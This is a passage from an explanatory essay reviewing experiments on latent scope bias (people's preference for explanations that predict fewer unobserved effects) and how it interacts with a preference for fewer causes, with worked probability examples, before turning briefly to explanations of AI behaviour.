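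The wording may have encouraged the narrow answer. "Spear fishermen also carry nets" suggests that hunters don't, so the hunter explanation would also make a prediction about nets, that there won't be one. Participants might also have wondered why the problem mentioned only the spear, since someone describing a fisherman in ordinary conversation would probably mention the net.

The second experiment avoided these difficulties by using pictures. Its 32 participants learned to recognise two kinds of monster, Bogwomblers and Queezlekins, and had to give each the right food. All the monsters had one body part in common, such as their arms, and all Queezlekins also had their own type of legs. The other body parts varied. Participants saw ten examples of each kind, and two of the ten Bogwomblers had Queezlekin legs, which showed that a Bogwombler could have them. In the test, participants fed new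 monsters, some of which stood behind a brick wall that hid their legs.

| Legs of the new monster | Chose Bogwombler food (narrow) | Chose Queezlekin food (broad) |
|---|---|---|
| Queezlekin legs visible | 27% | 73% |
| Other legs visible | 75% | 25% |
| Legs hidden | 69% | 31% |

People treated monsters with hidden legs almost as if they could see that the legs did not belong to a Queezlekin. They may have guessed what was behind the wall and relied on that guess, which researchers call inferred evidence. If so, they guessed poorly, because 12 of the 20 examples had Queezlekin legs.

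But the result might instead come from a rule participants learned while every body part was visible, which is to look for Queezlekin legs and call the monster a Bogwombler if it doesn't have them. That rule works well when nothing is hidden, and someone who had learned it might keep using it when a wall was in the way, without any dislike of unverified predictions. Participants also got about a quarter of the control problems wrong, so some of them had not fully learned the difference between the monsters.

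### Children

Johnston, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Little Bayesians or little Einsteins?*, found the preference in children aged four to eight. One of their experiments tested observed and latent scope together. As Johnson describes it, children heard about a pig that had eaten one of three magic acorns. The first kind of acorn gives a pig striped ears, the second gives it striped ears and whiskers, and the third gives it both and uncurls its tail. The children watched the pig grow stripes and whiskers, but a tree hid its tail. For each acorn, the experimenter asked whether the pig could have eaten it. The children then chose the one they thought it had eaten.

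There were four stories like this, and the analysis included 54 children aged five to eight. The table shows the average number of stories, out of four, in which the children gave each answer.

| Effects of the acorn | Judged possible | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 2.50 | 0.85 |
| Stripes and whiskers | 3.48 | 2.59 |
| Stripes, whiskers and a straight tail | 2.39 | 0.56 |

The children were right to prefer the second acorn to the first, which didn't explain the whiskers. They had no such reason to prefer it to the third, since nobody could see the tail. But the story didn't say how common each acorn was, and the children may have assumed that the most powerful kind was rare. They had also seen the pig's curly tail before the pig went behind the tree, so they could have assumed it was still curly.

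Johnston, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Probabilistic Versus Heuristic Accounts of Explanation in Children*, dealt with both problems by adapting Bonawitz and Lombrozo's toy, which had a light and a fan. Coins of one colour turned on the fan, and coins of another turned on both the fan and the light. Children aged four and five practised predicting what each coin would do, sometimes with part of the toy covered. If they guessed wrong, they saw what was under the cover. Those who kept making mistakes did not continue.

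For the test, the experimenter covered the light and showed the child a transparent bag of coins. They both closed their eyes, and the experimenter drew a coin and put it into the toy. The fan came on, and the child had to say which colour had gone in. In the first experiment, the bag held equal numbers of each colour. In the second, the coins that turned on both the fan and the light outnumbered the others four to one.

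| Fan-only coins | Fan-and-light coins | Probability of a fan-only coin | Children who chose the fan-only coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 24 of 31 (77%) |
| 2 | 8 | 20% | 11 of 32 (34%) |

When the numbers were equal, most children chose the coin that made no prediction about the light. When the broad explanation was four times as probable, most chose it instead. The results of the two experiments clearly differ, although a majority of 21 to 11 alone is not reliably different from an even split.

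The strong base rates may have outweighed the preference without removing it. Lombrozo treated students' choices between one cause and two as odds. If the children's choices are treated the same way, their odds for the fan-only coin were 3.4 to 1 when the true odds were even, and about 1 to 2 when the true odds were 1 to 4. In both cases the children favoured the narrow explanation more than the coins justified, by a factor of between two and three and a half. These figures are rough because there were so few children, and some who chose the less probable coin may just have been guessing.

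Surprisingly, young children took account of base rates while the adults in Khemlani and colleagues' second experiment apparently did not, but the children had an easier task. They could see the coins, and the odds were 4:1, whereas the adults read numbers that never favoured either disease by more than 2:1.

Each child had cards showing what the coins did, and the children might also have chosen the fan-only coin because its card looked more like a turning fan beside a covered light. Johnston and colleagues think this unlikely, because the children changed their answers when the numbers changed and because the four-year-olds, who should rely more on appearances, were no more biased than the five-year-olds. But a child could go by appearances when the bag gives no reason to choose either coin, and by the numbers when one colour is obviously more common. A difference between four-year-olds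 and five-year-olds would also be easy to miss in groups of about 15.

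## Is latent scope bias an error, and what produces it?

Someone who judges the narrow explanation more probable is mistaken only if the evidence is missing by accident. Both sides of the dispute over latent scope bias accept this, but they disagree about why people choose the hunter over the fisherman. In 2016 Johnson, with Greeshma Rajeev-Kumar and Frank Keil, argued that people guess what the missing evidence would show and then rely on that guess. Stephan challenged the bias in 2023 with six experiments on 2,200 people. Most participants answered correctly when they had the chance, and many of the others gave sensible reasons for preferring the narrow explanation. Khemlani and colleagues, now including Johnson, defended the bias in 2024.

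### Guessing the missing result

Suppose that a patient has one of two equally common diseases. Vilosa always causes abnormal levels of gludon, an invented blood substance. Pylium always causes abnormal levels of both gludon and lian. The patient's gludon is abnormal, and the laboratory has not yet sent the lian result. According to the inferred evidence account, people reason roughly like this:

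1. The lian result would settle the diagnosis, so they want to know it.
2. They don't have it, so they estimate it from how common abnormal lian is in general.
3. Abnormal lian is rare, so they guess that this patient's lian is normal.
4. They treat the guess as evidence. Normal lian would rule out Pylium, so they favour Vilosa.

Johnson thinks the habit is usually helpful, and compares it to the way people fill in gaps in what they see and remember. A detective who finds chemical traces of mud can infer that a carpet was muddy at the time of a crime, which may help identify the culprit. The detective's guess is based on evidence about that particular carpet, whereas the guess about the patient is based only on how common abnormal lian is among people in general.

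The table shows why this matters. It describes 200 patients, 100 with each disease, and assumes that other causes give abnormal lian to either 5% or 95% of people. (If both diseases are rare, these are also roughly the base rates of abnormal lian in the whole population.)

| People with abnormal lian from other causes | Lian result | Vilosa patients | Pylium patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Abnormal | 5 | 100 |
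| 5% | Normal | 95 | 0 |
| 95% | Abnormal | 95 | 100 |
| 95% | Normal | 5 | 0 |

When other causes are rare, 105 of the 200 patients still have abnormal lian, so guessing that a patient's lian is normal is wrong slightly more often than right. The 5% figure applies to everyone, but the doctor needs the figure for people who have one of these two diseases.

When other causes of abnormal lian are common, the guess that the patient has it is nearly always right. But that guess hardly helps to distinguish Pylium from Vilosa, because almost as many Vilosa patients as Pylium patients have abnormal lian.

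The same point can be put as an equation, where g is the probability that this patient's lian is abnormal:

P(Pylium) = g × P(Pylium | abnormal lian) + (1 − g) × P(Pylium | normal lian)

Normal lian rules out Pylium, so the second part is always zero. With the correct values, the first part is 105/200 × 100/105 = 50% when other causes are rare, and 195/200 × 100/195 = 50% when they are common. Someone who uses the general rate of 5% for g gets 5% × 100/105, or about 5%, and so becomes almost certain that the patient has Vilosa.

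Using the general rate causes little error when abnormal lian is common, since 95% × 100/195 is about 49%. To favour Pylium strongly, a person would also have to forget that Vilosa patients usually have abnormal lian from other causes. That would change the 100/195 to 1 and raise the answer to 95%. A strong preference for the broad explanation therefore takes two mistakes, whereas one is enough to produce a strong preference for the narrow explanation when the base rate is low.

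### Rare and common effects

If people reason this way, the bias should depend on how common the unobserved effect is. Johnson first tested this with 33 people, who diagnosed patients, trees, robots and a spaceship. In one problem, a robot's signal DUF was active, and nobody knew whether its signal XGR was. One fault always activated DUF, and an equally common fault always activated both. Participants learned how many of 500 other robots had XGR active. Another 34 people saw the same problems but instead learned how common the observed effect was. The table gives the average answers on a scale from −5 to 5, where negative numbers favour the narrow explanation.

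| Stated base rate | For the unobserved effect | For the observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.95 | −0.54 |
| 35% | −1.25 | −0.50 |
| 65% | 0.86 | −0.96 |
| 95% | 2.80 | −1.18 |

People favoured the narrow explanation when the unobserved effect was rare and the broad one when it was common. The base rate of the observed effect mattered much less, as the account predicts, because people don't need to guess whether an effect occurred when they have already seen it.

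Each person saw all four rates, though, which may have suggested that they should use them. Johnson therefore gave 293 other people the problem about gludon and lian with only one rate each. The averages were −0.64 when 25% of people had abnormal lian, −0.13 at 50% and 0.20 at 75%. With about 100 people per rate, only the first average is clearly different from zero. The bias appeared again when the effect was rare, but the evidence that it reverses when the effect is common is much weaker here.

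This experiment also tested two other explanations. Participants might have thought that Pylium was less common than Vilosa, or that someone with abnormal gludon was less likely to have abnormal lian. Johnson asked participants about both beliefs, and neither predicted their diagnoses once the analysis included the base rate of abnormal lian.

More direct evidence that people guess the missing effect comes from a problem about deer. Two species, equally common in a meadow, have white spots, but only one is said to have semi-hollow antlers. You see a deer with white spots and can't tell what its antlers are like. When the problem said that no other species had semi-hollow antlers, 90 people favoured the narrow species, the one whose antlers weren't mentioned, by 0.56 points. When most other species had them, the average was 0.03, so there was no preference. In a companion study, 89 people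 estimated the probability that the deer had such antlers. The average was 36% when no other species had them and 63% when most did.

The 36% is clearly too low. If one of two equally common species has the antlers and no other species does, the probability is 50%. The 63% may be reasonable, because readers were not told that the narrow species lacked the antlers and could assume that it resembled most other deer.

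Johnson also asked 158 people to rank four base rates by how useful they would be for a diagnosis. People most often ranked the base rate of the unobserved effect first (32% of rankings), although it is useless to anyone who has the base rates of the two causes. The base rate of the broad cause came first in 29%, so this result supports the account only modestly.

### How easily would you have noticed it?

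Stephan accepts that people sometimes guess whether an unobserved effect is present, but thinks they often have a better reason for their guess than a base rate. They consider the effect's diagnosability, which is how easily someone would have noticed it if it were present. For example, a fishing net is about as easy to see as a spear, so if you have seen a tribesman's spear but no net, he probably isn't carrying a net.

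Suppose you would notice a net 80% of the time when there is one, but could never be sure that there isn't one. You would fail to see a net on every hunter and on 20% of fishermen, so not seeing one would give odds of 5:1 in favour of the hunter. If fishermen had a golden molar instead, which you would notice only 5% of the time, the odds would be about 1.05:1.

This inference is sound only if your chance of not knowing about the net depends on whether the man is a hunter or a fisherman. If a bush hides most of him, you wouldn't know in either case, so your ignorance isn't evidence of which he is. The original problem doesn't say why you don't know. Readers can reasonably assume they would have seen a net if he had one, but the problem doesn't require that assumption.

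In Experiment 1b, Stephan compared nets with golden molars, testing 50 people on each version. In the molar version, both groups wore colourful headdresses instead of carrying spears. Participants answered on a scale whose midpoint was labelled "50:50 (both equally likely)". For the net, 74% chose the midpoint, 24% favoured the hunter and one person favoured the fisherman. For the molar, everyone chose the midpoint. Seven people in the net version wrote that they would probably have seen a net, and nobody gave the equivalent reason for the molar.

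Experiment 1c repeated the comparison with 252 people and problems about a desert plant, a stamp and a Swiss watch. A plant's thick green leaves, for example, are easier to notice than venom in its stem. The average was −0.48 when the unobserved feature was easy to notice and 0.06 when it was hard to notice. This difference appeared in the plant and stamp problems, but almost everyone judged the watch problem correctly in both versions.

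Diagnosability therefore affects the preference, and where it does, the preference need not be a mistake. In their reply, Khemlani and colleagues acknowledge that 28 of the 33 effects in the original spell experiments, such as red bumps, were easy to notice. But they point out that the bias also appeared with blood chemicals, which only a test can detect, and when participants knew why a result was missing.

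Stephan doubts that those reasons were good enough. A laboratory may have returned only one result because a quick test was positive for the first substance only, and the second needs further checks. In a supplementary study, Stephan used a reason with no possible link to the result. Participants imagined spilling coffee on the laboratory's letter and staining over one of the two results. Only 12% of participants given this reason favoured the narrow disease, compared with 29% of those given no reason.

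Stephan describes the average with the coffee stain, −0.17, as close to zero and not significantly different from it. But Johnson had found almost the same average, −0.18, when the laboratory had not yet sent the result. That study had 290 participants, and the preference was statistically significant. The two researchers may well have measured the same small preference and described it differently.

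Their results do conflict on whether giving a reason makes a difference. Johnson's average was −0.20 without a reason, so giving the laboratory's delay as the reason had no detectable effect. But each of Johnson's participants judged some patients with a reason and some without, and may have carried the reason over from one patient to the next. The same participants favoured the narrow disease much more (−0.85) when the description didn't mention the second substance at all. This supports Stephan's general point that people read meaning into the way a problem presents missing information.

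Diagnosability can't explain every result. In another of Johnson's experiments, 82 people favoured the narrow diagnosis when a technician's handwriting was illegible (−0.33), and more strongly when no test for the substance existed (−0.92). Neither reason gives any clue about the patient's blood. Johnson suggests that people find it harder to imagine a positive result when nobody could obtain one. But the experiment asked for the most satisfying explanation, and people may dislike an explanation they can never confirm, even if they think it just as probable.

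### What does "satisfying" mean?

The word "satisfying" is also ambiguous when the unobserved effects are harmful. Someone could call a spell that causes fewer symptoms more satisfying just because it is better news. Stephan tested this in Experiment 2a with 308 people and two invented gene mutations. Some participants were told that the mutations' effects shortened life, and others that they lengthened it.

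When the effects were harmful, 26% of people judging satisfaction preferred the narrow mutation, compared with 10% of those judging probability. When the effects were beneficial, 24% of those judging satisfaction preferred the broad mutation, compared with 12% of those judging probability. About a fifth of the people judging satisfaction explained their answers in terms of what would be best for the patient. One wrote that it would be "ideal" if the patient had only the mutation with one bad effect.

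These results are tentative, because the main statistical test did not show that the effect of good or bad outcomes depended on the wording of the question. Stephan had also asked which mutation "would be" most satisfying, which may have encouraged people to say what they hoped for. Experiment 2b therefore compared three wordings, testing each with 240 people and using only harmful effects.

| Which explanation... | Chose neither | Preferred narrow |
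|---|---|---|
| is the most probable? | 83% | 11% |
| is the most satisfying? | 69% | 22% |
| would be the most satisfying? | 67% | 28% |

Asking people which explanation is most satisfying, instead of most probable, doubled the share who preferred the narrow one. But only 5% of the people who read that wording clearly referred to the patient's interests, so this misunderstanding explains at most about half of the increase. The others may have disliked an unconfirmed prediction even though they knew it didn't change the probability.

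The wording of the question can't explain the bias in general, because people have often favoured the narrow explanation when asked about likelihood. In Khemlani and colleagues' free-response studies, participants named the narrow disease slightly more often when asked for the most likely explanation than when asked for the most satisfying one. Researchers studying errors in judging probability should still ask about probability, as Stephan recommends.

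### Forced choices and free answers

The largest difference between experiments comes from which answers people are allowed to give. In Experiment 1a, Stephan made people choose between the hunter and the fisherman, with 40 people per version. In the net version, 80% chose the hunter, and in the molar version, 93% did. But when Stephan asked what they would have written if they could have answered freely, 13 people in the net version and 16 in the molar version clearly said that both were equally likely.

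Only three people in the molar version chose the fisherman, so at least 13 of the 16 who considered the answers equally likely must have chosen the hunter. Some people in that version had another reason for their choice, such as that fishermen would be out on the water and harder to meet on land. Experiment 1b used a scale that let people say the answers were equally likely, and the preference for the hunter fell to 24% in the net version and to zero in the molar version.

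A forced choice clearly exaggerates the strength of people's preferences, but it doesn't explain why nearly all of them favor the same explanation, because people with no preference should divide about evenly. A very weak preference for the narrow explanation may break the tie, perhaps with help from details like the fishermen's habits. Khemlani and colleagues add that people outside the laboratory often have to commit to one answer. A doctor who thinks two diseases equally likely may still have to treat one first, and if every doctor chose the narrow diagnosis, they would always treat the other disease second.

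The scale may have the opposite problem. A label for "equally likely" can remind people of a possibility they hadn't considered. Free responses avoid both problems, since participants see no list of answers and can say they don't know. In their two free-response studies, Khemlani and colleagues classified 127 of the 187 participants as showing the bias, which is the best evidence against Stephan's conclusion that only a minority has it.

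However, the participants did not learn why some of the patient's symptoms were unknown, so they may have assumed they would have heard if the patient had them. The reply lists three experiments with free responses, including the original one from the Harry Potter study, and none of them explained why evidence was missing. Nobody seems to have combined free responses with an explanation for the missing evidence, like the coffee stain. That experiment would show how much of the majority remains when the evidence is clearly missing by accident.

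Khemlani and colleagues also support their case with a review of 44 studies, made up of 35 earlier ones, seven by Stephan and their own two. Most found a preference for narrow explanations, across diseases, animals, products and people's motives. The review lists the findings but does not estimate an average size for the effect. All but one of the 35 earlier studies had at least one of the review's four authors on them. The review is good evidence that the preference is usually in the same direction, but Stephan's main objection is about its size and how many people share it.

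### How many people make the mistake?

Stephan's Experiment 3 comes closest to isolating the error. Its 560 participants read about ducks on a mountain lake. One mutation gives a duck a blue beak and blue feet, another only a blue beak, and a third only blue feet. All three are equally common and occur independently. An automatic camera has photographed a duck with a blue beak, but its feet are under water. Other participants saw a duck with blue feet and its head under water. Participants could choose one mutation as more probable or answer that both were equally likely.

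Half of the participants also learned that only 5% of the ducks had the hidden feature. In that group 12% favoured the narrow explanation, with an average of −0.28. In the other group 6% did, with an average of −0.04, which is not reliably different from zero.

The 5% figure is misleading. Few ducks on the lake have blue feet, but about half of those with blue beaks do, because the mutation that causes both is as common as the one that affects only the beak. Twelve people wrote that they had relied on the low rate, including one who thought it "highly likely" that the duck had only a blue beak. Stephan accepts that these twelve made the error Johnson describes.

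In this experiment, the bias survived all of Stephan's controls at once only among participants who learned that the hidden feature was rare, and it almost disappeared among the others. Khemlani and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that the bias is robust to all these controls, but the result supports the inferred evidence account better than it supports that claim.

They also argue that people can't always put their assumptions into words, so Stephan shouldn't conclude much from how few participants mentioned base rates. This is a fair general point, but the written reasons seem to have captured people's reasoning well here. About 34 people favoured the narrow explanation in the group that knew the rate, compared with 16 in the other group. Twelve people who mentioned the rate would account for two thirds of that difference.

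Stephan's participants were probably more careful than most people. Before answering the duck problem, they had to pass a test on what the mutations did and how common they were, and Stephan excluded anyone who needed more than three attempts. This may be why the 5% rate had much less influence than in Johnson's first experiment, where the average at the same rate was −1.95. Among people who have just shown they know the explanations are equally common, perhaps one in ten makes the mistake when the effect is rare. The share could easily be higher among people who read quickly or forget the base rates.

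Other researchers have also found that people differ a good deal. In *How does the latent scope bias occur?*, a 2022 conference paper, Yuki Tsukamura, Taisei Wakai, Asaya Shimojo and Kazuhiro Ueda measured how probable people thought each explanation was and compared two mathematical models of their answers. In one model, people underestimate the unobserved effect and then reason by Bayes' rule. In the other, they choose according to psychological utility, or how much they value an explanation. The Bayesian model did better, which Tsukamura and the others take as support for inferred evidence.

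But the model doesn't show where the low estimate comes from. People could give the same answers whether they think an effect is absent because it is generally rare or because they would have noticed it. Both kinds of reasoning were possible because the paper's problems gave no reason for the missing evidence. Tsukamura, Wakai and colleagues (2022) published a closely related journal article on the modelling, but the journal has since marked it *Retraction*, with no reason given in the listing. The conference paper is a separate publication, but this is still a reason to wait for another team to repeat the modelling before relying on it.

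Khemlani and colleagues accept that the bias varies widely between people but argue that it can still matter, because a few people may make large errors and small leanings can produce one-sided results when people have to choose. Stephan would presumably agree about forced choices. But an average preference in a group is not evidence that a typical member has that preference, and in Stephan's experiments with a scale, a minority produced nearly all of the average preference.

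### When the effect is not rare

Several results are hard to explain with the inferred evidence account, because people preferred the narrow explanation even when the unobserved effect was fairly common. Of the 20 example monsters that Sussman and colleagues used, 12 had the legs that pointed to the broad category, but most participants still chose the narrow one when a wall hid the legs. In Johnston and colleagues' experiment with equal numbers of coins, half of the coins would have turned on the light, yet 77% of the children chose the coin that wouldn't. Stephan points out that a low base rate can't explain the children's choices.

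Diagnosability doesn't easily explain it either. The children knew that a cover hid the light, and people could see the wall in front of the monsters.

Johnson found a similar problem with more familiar objects. One group of people estimated how common features were, and another group categorised objects whose features were partly unknown. For example, two types of clock were rectangular, but one type also had a second feature, either being red or needing batteries. People preferred the narrow category by an average of 0.63 points when the extra feature was rare, such as being red, and by 0.25 points when it was common, such as needing batteries. The account predicts no preference or a reversal for the common features, which had an average estimated rate of 80%.

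The difference between 0.63 and 0.25 is also weaker support for the account than it seems. Many of the rare features were easy to see, such as a mushroom's yellow spots or a bicycle's transparent frame, while several of the common ones were harder, such as a fish's jaw or a clock's need for batteries. People may have rejected the red clock because they would have noticed the colour, not because few clocks are red.

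Representativeness, which Johnson considers, probably also adds to the preference. It is the tendency to judge an explanation by how closely its predictions resemble what one has seen. You have seen a spear, and "hunter" predicts only a spear, so it is the closer match. This favours the narrow explanation however common the other effect is. It can't be the whole answer, because people changed their minds when Johnson changed the base rates.

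Another of Johnson's suggestions builds on the finding that people count failed predictions more heavily than successful ones. If a net is as likely to be present as absent, people may give its possible absence more weight than its possible presence. They would then favour the hunter without believing that the net is probably absent. This could also explain why people in the original spell experiments preferred the narrow spell, even though others rated the unobserved symptom as about equally likely to be present or absent.

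A few of Stephan's participants described correcting a first impulse. One wrote that they would have chosen the narrow mutation at first, but then realised that the duck's hidden beak could be either colour. Stephan suggests that people would show more bias if they had to answer quickly, and that the bias may be stronger in children and weaken as they grow up. A test under time pressure could help separate the accounts of the bias if it also varied how common the hidden effect was. People who only match predictions to what they see should favour the narrow explanation however common the hidden effect is, while people who guess the missing effect should change their answer as it becomes more common.

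## What happens when the explanation with fewer causes predicts more unobserved effects?

The two preferences then conflict. A cause that can explain everything observed often has other effects too, and usually nobody has checked them all. People who prefer fewer causes will favour it, but people who dislike unconfirmed predictions will rate it lower.

One change to Treda's case creates the conflict. Suppose Tritchet's syndrome, besides causing sore minttels and purple spots, always raises the level of a blood chemical that nothing else raises, and nobody has tested Treda's blood. The rival diagnosis is still Morad's disease, which causes only the sore minttels, together with a Humel infection, which causes only the spots. The simplicity preference favours the syndrome because it is a single cause, but latent scope bias favours the disease and the infection because only the syndrome predicts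 a raised level.

### Treda's blood test

Suppose each of the three conditions is present in 10% of aliens, independently of the others. The table sorts 1,000 aliens by their conditions.

| Conditions | Aliens | With both symptoms | With a raised chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syndrome, with or without the others | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Disease and infection, without the syndrome | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Any other combination, or none | 891 | 0 | 0 |

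Of the 109 aliens with both symptoms, 100 have the syndrome, so the probability that Treda has it is about 92%. The probability that Treda's chemical is raised is also about 92%, because only the syndrome raises it.

Now suppose the doctor estimates the missing result from how common a raised level is among all aliens, which is 10%, as the inferred evidence account describes. A normal level would rule out the syndrome, so the doctor concludes that the syndrome is only 10% probable and rejects a diagnosis that would be right about eleven times in twelve. The syndrome's prior probability is also 10%, so the doctor has ignored the sore minttels and the spots.

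The syndrome does well here whatever the base rate, provided that all three conditions are equally common. If each has base rate p:

P(syndrome | both symptoms) = p / (p + (1 − p)p²) = 1 / (1 + p(1 − p))

Since p(1 − p) is at most a quarter, the probability is always at least 80%. But if the syndrome affects 1% of aliens and the other conditions affect 30% each, only about 10% of aliens with both symptoms have the syndrome. The latent scope bias then leads people towards the right diagnosis, while the simplicity preference leads them towards the wrong one. Someone with both tendencies might end up close to the truth, but only by luck.

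The conflict may also disappear if most aliens have a raised level for other reasons, because a doctor who guessed from the general rate would expect Treda to have a raised level too.

It also matters why nobody knows whether the effect is present. Suppose the syndrome turned an alien's ears blue instead, and the doctor would notice blue ears 90% of the time. The doctor would miss the blue ears of 10 of the 100 aliens with the syndrome. If the doctor has noticed nothing, the comparison is between those 10 aliens and the 9 with both the disease and the infection, so the probability of the syndrome falls from 92% to 53%. The doctor then has good reason to be less confident in the syndrome, but not to reject it.

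### Which preference is stronger?

There appears to be no experiment in which people choose between one cause that predicts an unchecked effect and two causes that don't. The syndrome in Lombrozo's study predicted only the symptoms people already knew about, and Khemlani and colleagues compared one single cause with another.

In the Nagoya study, which comes closest to this question, Shimojo and colleagues varied both latent scope and the number of causes. In one problem, a patient called James has one symptom of an invented disease, and the doctor lacks the equipment to check for the other. Students rated how probable the diagnosis was. In some versions, every diagnosis predicted two symptoms, and the doctor had observed either one or both. In others, the doctor had observed one symptom, and some diagnoses also predicted an unchecked one. The table gives the effect sizes, roughly the share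 of the variation in ratings that each factor explains. By the usual convention, 0.01 is small and 0.14 is large.

| Symptoms | Students | Taught about simplicity and scope first? | Latent scope | Number of causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two predicted, one or both observed | 66 | No | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Two predicted, one or both observed | 61 | Yes | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| One observed, with or without an unchecked one | 66 | No | 0.37 | 0.003 |
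| One observed, with or without an unchecked one | 62 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The 0.55 figure exaggerates the bias, because a second observed symptom is real evidence for a disease. The last two rows are a fairer test, since the doctor has observed one symptom in every case. Latent scope still mattered far more than the number of causes in those rows. The two factors also didn't interact, so an unchecked symptom lowered the ratings about as much for one disease as for two. The students therefore probably rated two diseases with no unchecked symptoms above one disease with an unchecked symptom.

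This result does not clearly show that latent scope bias outweighs the preference for fewer causes, because the students were not choosing between competing explanations. Each diagnosis was for a different patient, although students could reread all four at the end and revise their ratings. They also knew the prior probability of having both diseases, and people show little preference for fewer causes when they have that information.

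Shimojo and colleagues conclude that teaching students about the number of causes and latent scope strengthened the effects of both. The effect of the number of causes was larger among the students who had been taught, but the effect of latent scope was smaller. Perhaps the lesson made some of them realise that an unobserved symptom might still be present. The taught and untaught groups were made up of different students, though, so it is hard to be sure that the lesson caused the difference.

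A conference abstract by Shimojo, Miwa and Terai, *An Empirical investigation of JointSeparate Effect on Preference of Causal Explanation*, reports that latent scope had a large effect on how good people thought an explanation was, whether they judged explanations together or separately. The effect of simplicity differed between the two conditions. So the Nagoya ratings may not predict which diagnosis people would choose if they saw both.

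Two studies in Johnson's thesis suggest that the preference for simpler explanations might outweigh latent scope bias. Both used stories about snails that drive fish and crayfish out of lakes, and neither gave base rates. Given a choice between one cause and two, 70% of people chose the single cause in all three problems. Given a choice between a narrow explanation and a broad one, 46% chose the narrow one in all three, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. But one cause is often more probable than two, while the narrow explanation was no more probable than the broad one, so some of the 70% were probably judging the odds sensibly.

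These results are compatible if people give the unchecked effect more weight when they know how probable the combination of causes is. An experiment could test this by giving the modified version of Treda's problem to two groups and telling only one group how many aliens have both the disease and the infection.

Missing information doesn't always count against the explanation with fewer causes. In the *Paradoxical parsimony* experiment, people were less likely to say that both visible ingredients of a potion mattered when a cloth hid other ingredients. However, the cloth hid possible causes, whereas Treda's doctor is missing information about an effect.

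### Treating the chosen explanation as certain

When people predict what else will happen, they tend to rely on the explanation they favour and ignore the other one. Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020) report this pattern across eight studies in *Belief digitization*. People accepted that the less plausible explanation might be true, but made predictions as if it were false.

In the basic design of *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (Johnson, Merchant and Keil, 2015), participants were told that juga snails make a lake lose both its sculpin fish and its crayfish, scuta snails only the sculpin, and aspera snails only the crayfish. They were also told that Crescent Lake had lost both animals. Participants chose the most satisfying explanation and then estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that the lake also had a proliferation of bacteria.

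The problem said that bacteria proliferate "usually" or "occasionally" in lakes with juga snails, and likewise in lakes with both of the other species. If A is the favoured explanation, B its rival and Z the bacteria, and one of the two explanations must be true, the correct estimate is:

P(Z) = P(A) × P(Z | A) + P(B) × P(Z | B)

The estimate should weight each explanation by its probability. Someone who treats A as certain uses only P(Z | A), so their estimate will not change if the rival explanation produces Z "usually" rather than "occasionally."

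The main analysis of the first study covers only the 78 of the 112 people included who chose the juga snails or their equivalent in all three problems, but the results were similar for the whole group. Johnson's thesis reports this study and five others with the same design. In one, the favoured explanation had narrower latent scope instead of fewer causes. In the last three, the researchers supplied the probabilities of the explanations. The table gives the average estimates for the further effect, such as the bacteria.

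| Basis for favouring one explanation | People | "Occasionally" for both | "Usually" for the favoured one only | "Usually" for the rival only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer causes; people chose one | 78 | 51% | 72% | 49% |
| Narrower latent scope; people chose one | 50 | 53% | 60% | 53% |
| Fewer causes; people rated the probability of each | 72 | 60% | 71% | 59% |
| 65% of such lakes have one cause and 35% the other | 73 | 54% | 67% | 56% |
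| This lake has a 65% chance of one cause and 35% of the other | 91 | 66% | 72% | 61% |
| As above, with "usually" given as 80% and "occasionally" as 20% | 72 | 34% | 65% | 48% |

In the first five rows, people's estimates rose when the favoured explanation made the further effect more likely, but not reliably when the rival did. The third row is the clearest example. People there put the single cause at 66% on average and the two causes at 34%, so the rival should have had about half as much influence as the favoured explanation, but it had no detectable influence.

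This study alone is weak evidence. The favoured explanation moved the average by about 10 points, so the rival should have moved it by only about 5, which is hard to detect with 72 people. When Johnson and colleagues compared each person's predictions with that person's own probabilities, the shortfall was statistically significant, but the data were only 1.4 times as likely if there was a real shortfall as if there was none. The stronger evidence is that the rival did not reliably raise the estimates in any of five consecutive studies.

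The evidence is weakest for latent scope. Only 50 people consistently chose the narrow explanation, and it moved their predictions by just 7 points. Khemlani and colleagues, in their 2024 reply to Stephan, cite this study as evidence that people treat a narrow explanation as certain once they prefer it. The averages fit this claim, but the study would need more participants to support it convincingly.

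In the last row, where people had every number they needed, the rival finally made a difference. The correct estimates there were 20%, 59% and 41%:

65% × 20% + 35% × 20% = 20%

65% × 80% + 35% × 20% = 59%

65% × 20% + 35% × 80% = 41%

Someone who treated the favoured explanation as certain would have answered 20%, 80% and 20%. People's average answers were 34%, 65% and 48%, much closer to the correct pattern. Johnson found that they still gave the rival explanation too little weight, but they evidently knew it was relevant. Stating the percentages may have prompted them to calculate, or it may have made the difference between "usually" and "occasionally" clearer.

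Johnson and colleagues think that people normally make these predictions by imagining what would happen if an explanation were true. Doing this for two explanations and combining the results is difficult, so people imagine only the more plausible one. This account fits the improvement in the last row, since people given all the numbers can do the arithmetic without imagining either lake. It also fits an older finding about categories. Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross showed people drawings by several children and then a new triangle, which people thought was probably by a child called Bob. Although people were only about 60% confident that it was Bob's, they predicted its colour from his drawings alone.

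Choosing an explanation can also affect what people decide to do. Khemlani and colleagues' review includes four studies of consumer products. In one, people favoured the narrow explanation when asked what had caused an outcome, but showed no such preference when choosing which product to buy. In another, people had to identify the cause first, and the preference carried over to their choice of product.

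If people treated Treda's case in the same way, a slight lean towards either diagnosis could reverse their prediction. A doctor who settled on the syndrome would be certain that the chemical was raised, which is close to the correct probability of 92%, while a doctor who settled on the disease and the infection would expect it to be normal. Either doctor might see no point in ordering the blood test, but only the second would be likely to treat the wrong condition. That mistake could also be hard to correct later. Lombrozo found that people who choose an improbable single cause tend to overestimate how common it is, and a doctor who chose the pair might similarly misremember the frequencies.

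## Does AI behaviour have one cause or several?

Some explanations of AI behaviour attribute everything a system does to one familiar process, such as autocomplete, while others name several contributing causes. Treda's doctor could work out whether one cause or two was more likely, because the problem listed every possible cause and how common it was. Nobody has such a list for a chatbot, so researchers look for causes inside the model, strengthen or suppress them, and check whether the answer changes.

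Adding causes to an explanation improves it only if they affect the behaviour in ways the first cause doesn't explain. Extra causes can't make an explanation more probable, so the claim that autocomplete and a calculation both contributed to the behaviour can't be more probable than the claim that autocomplete contributed.

### What the analogies claim

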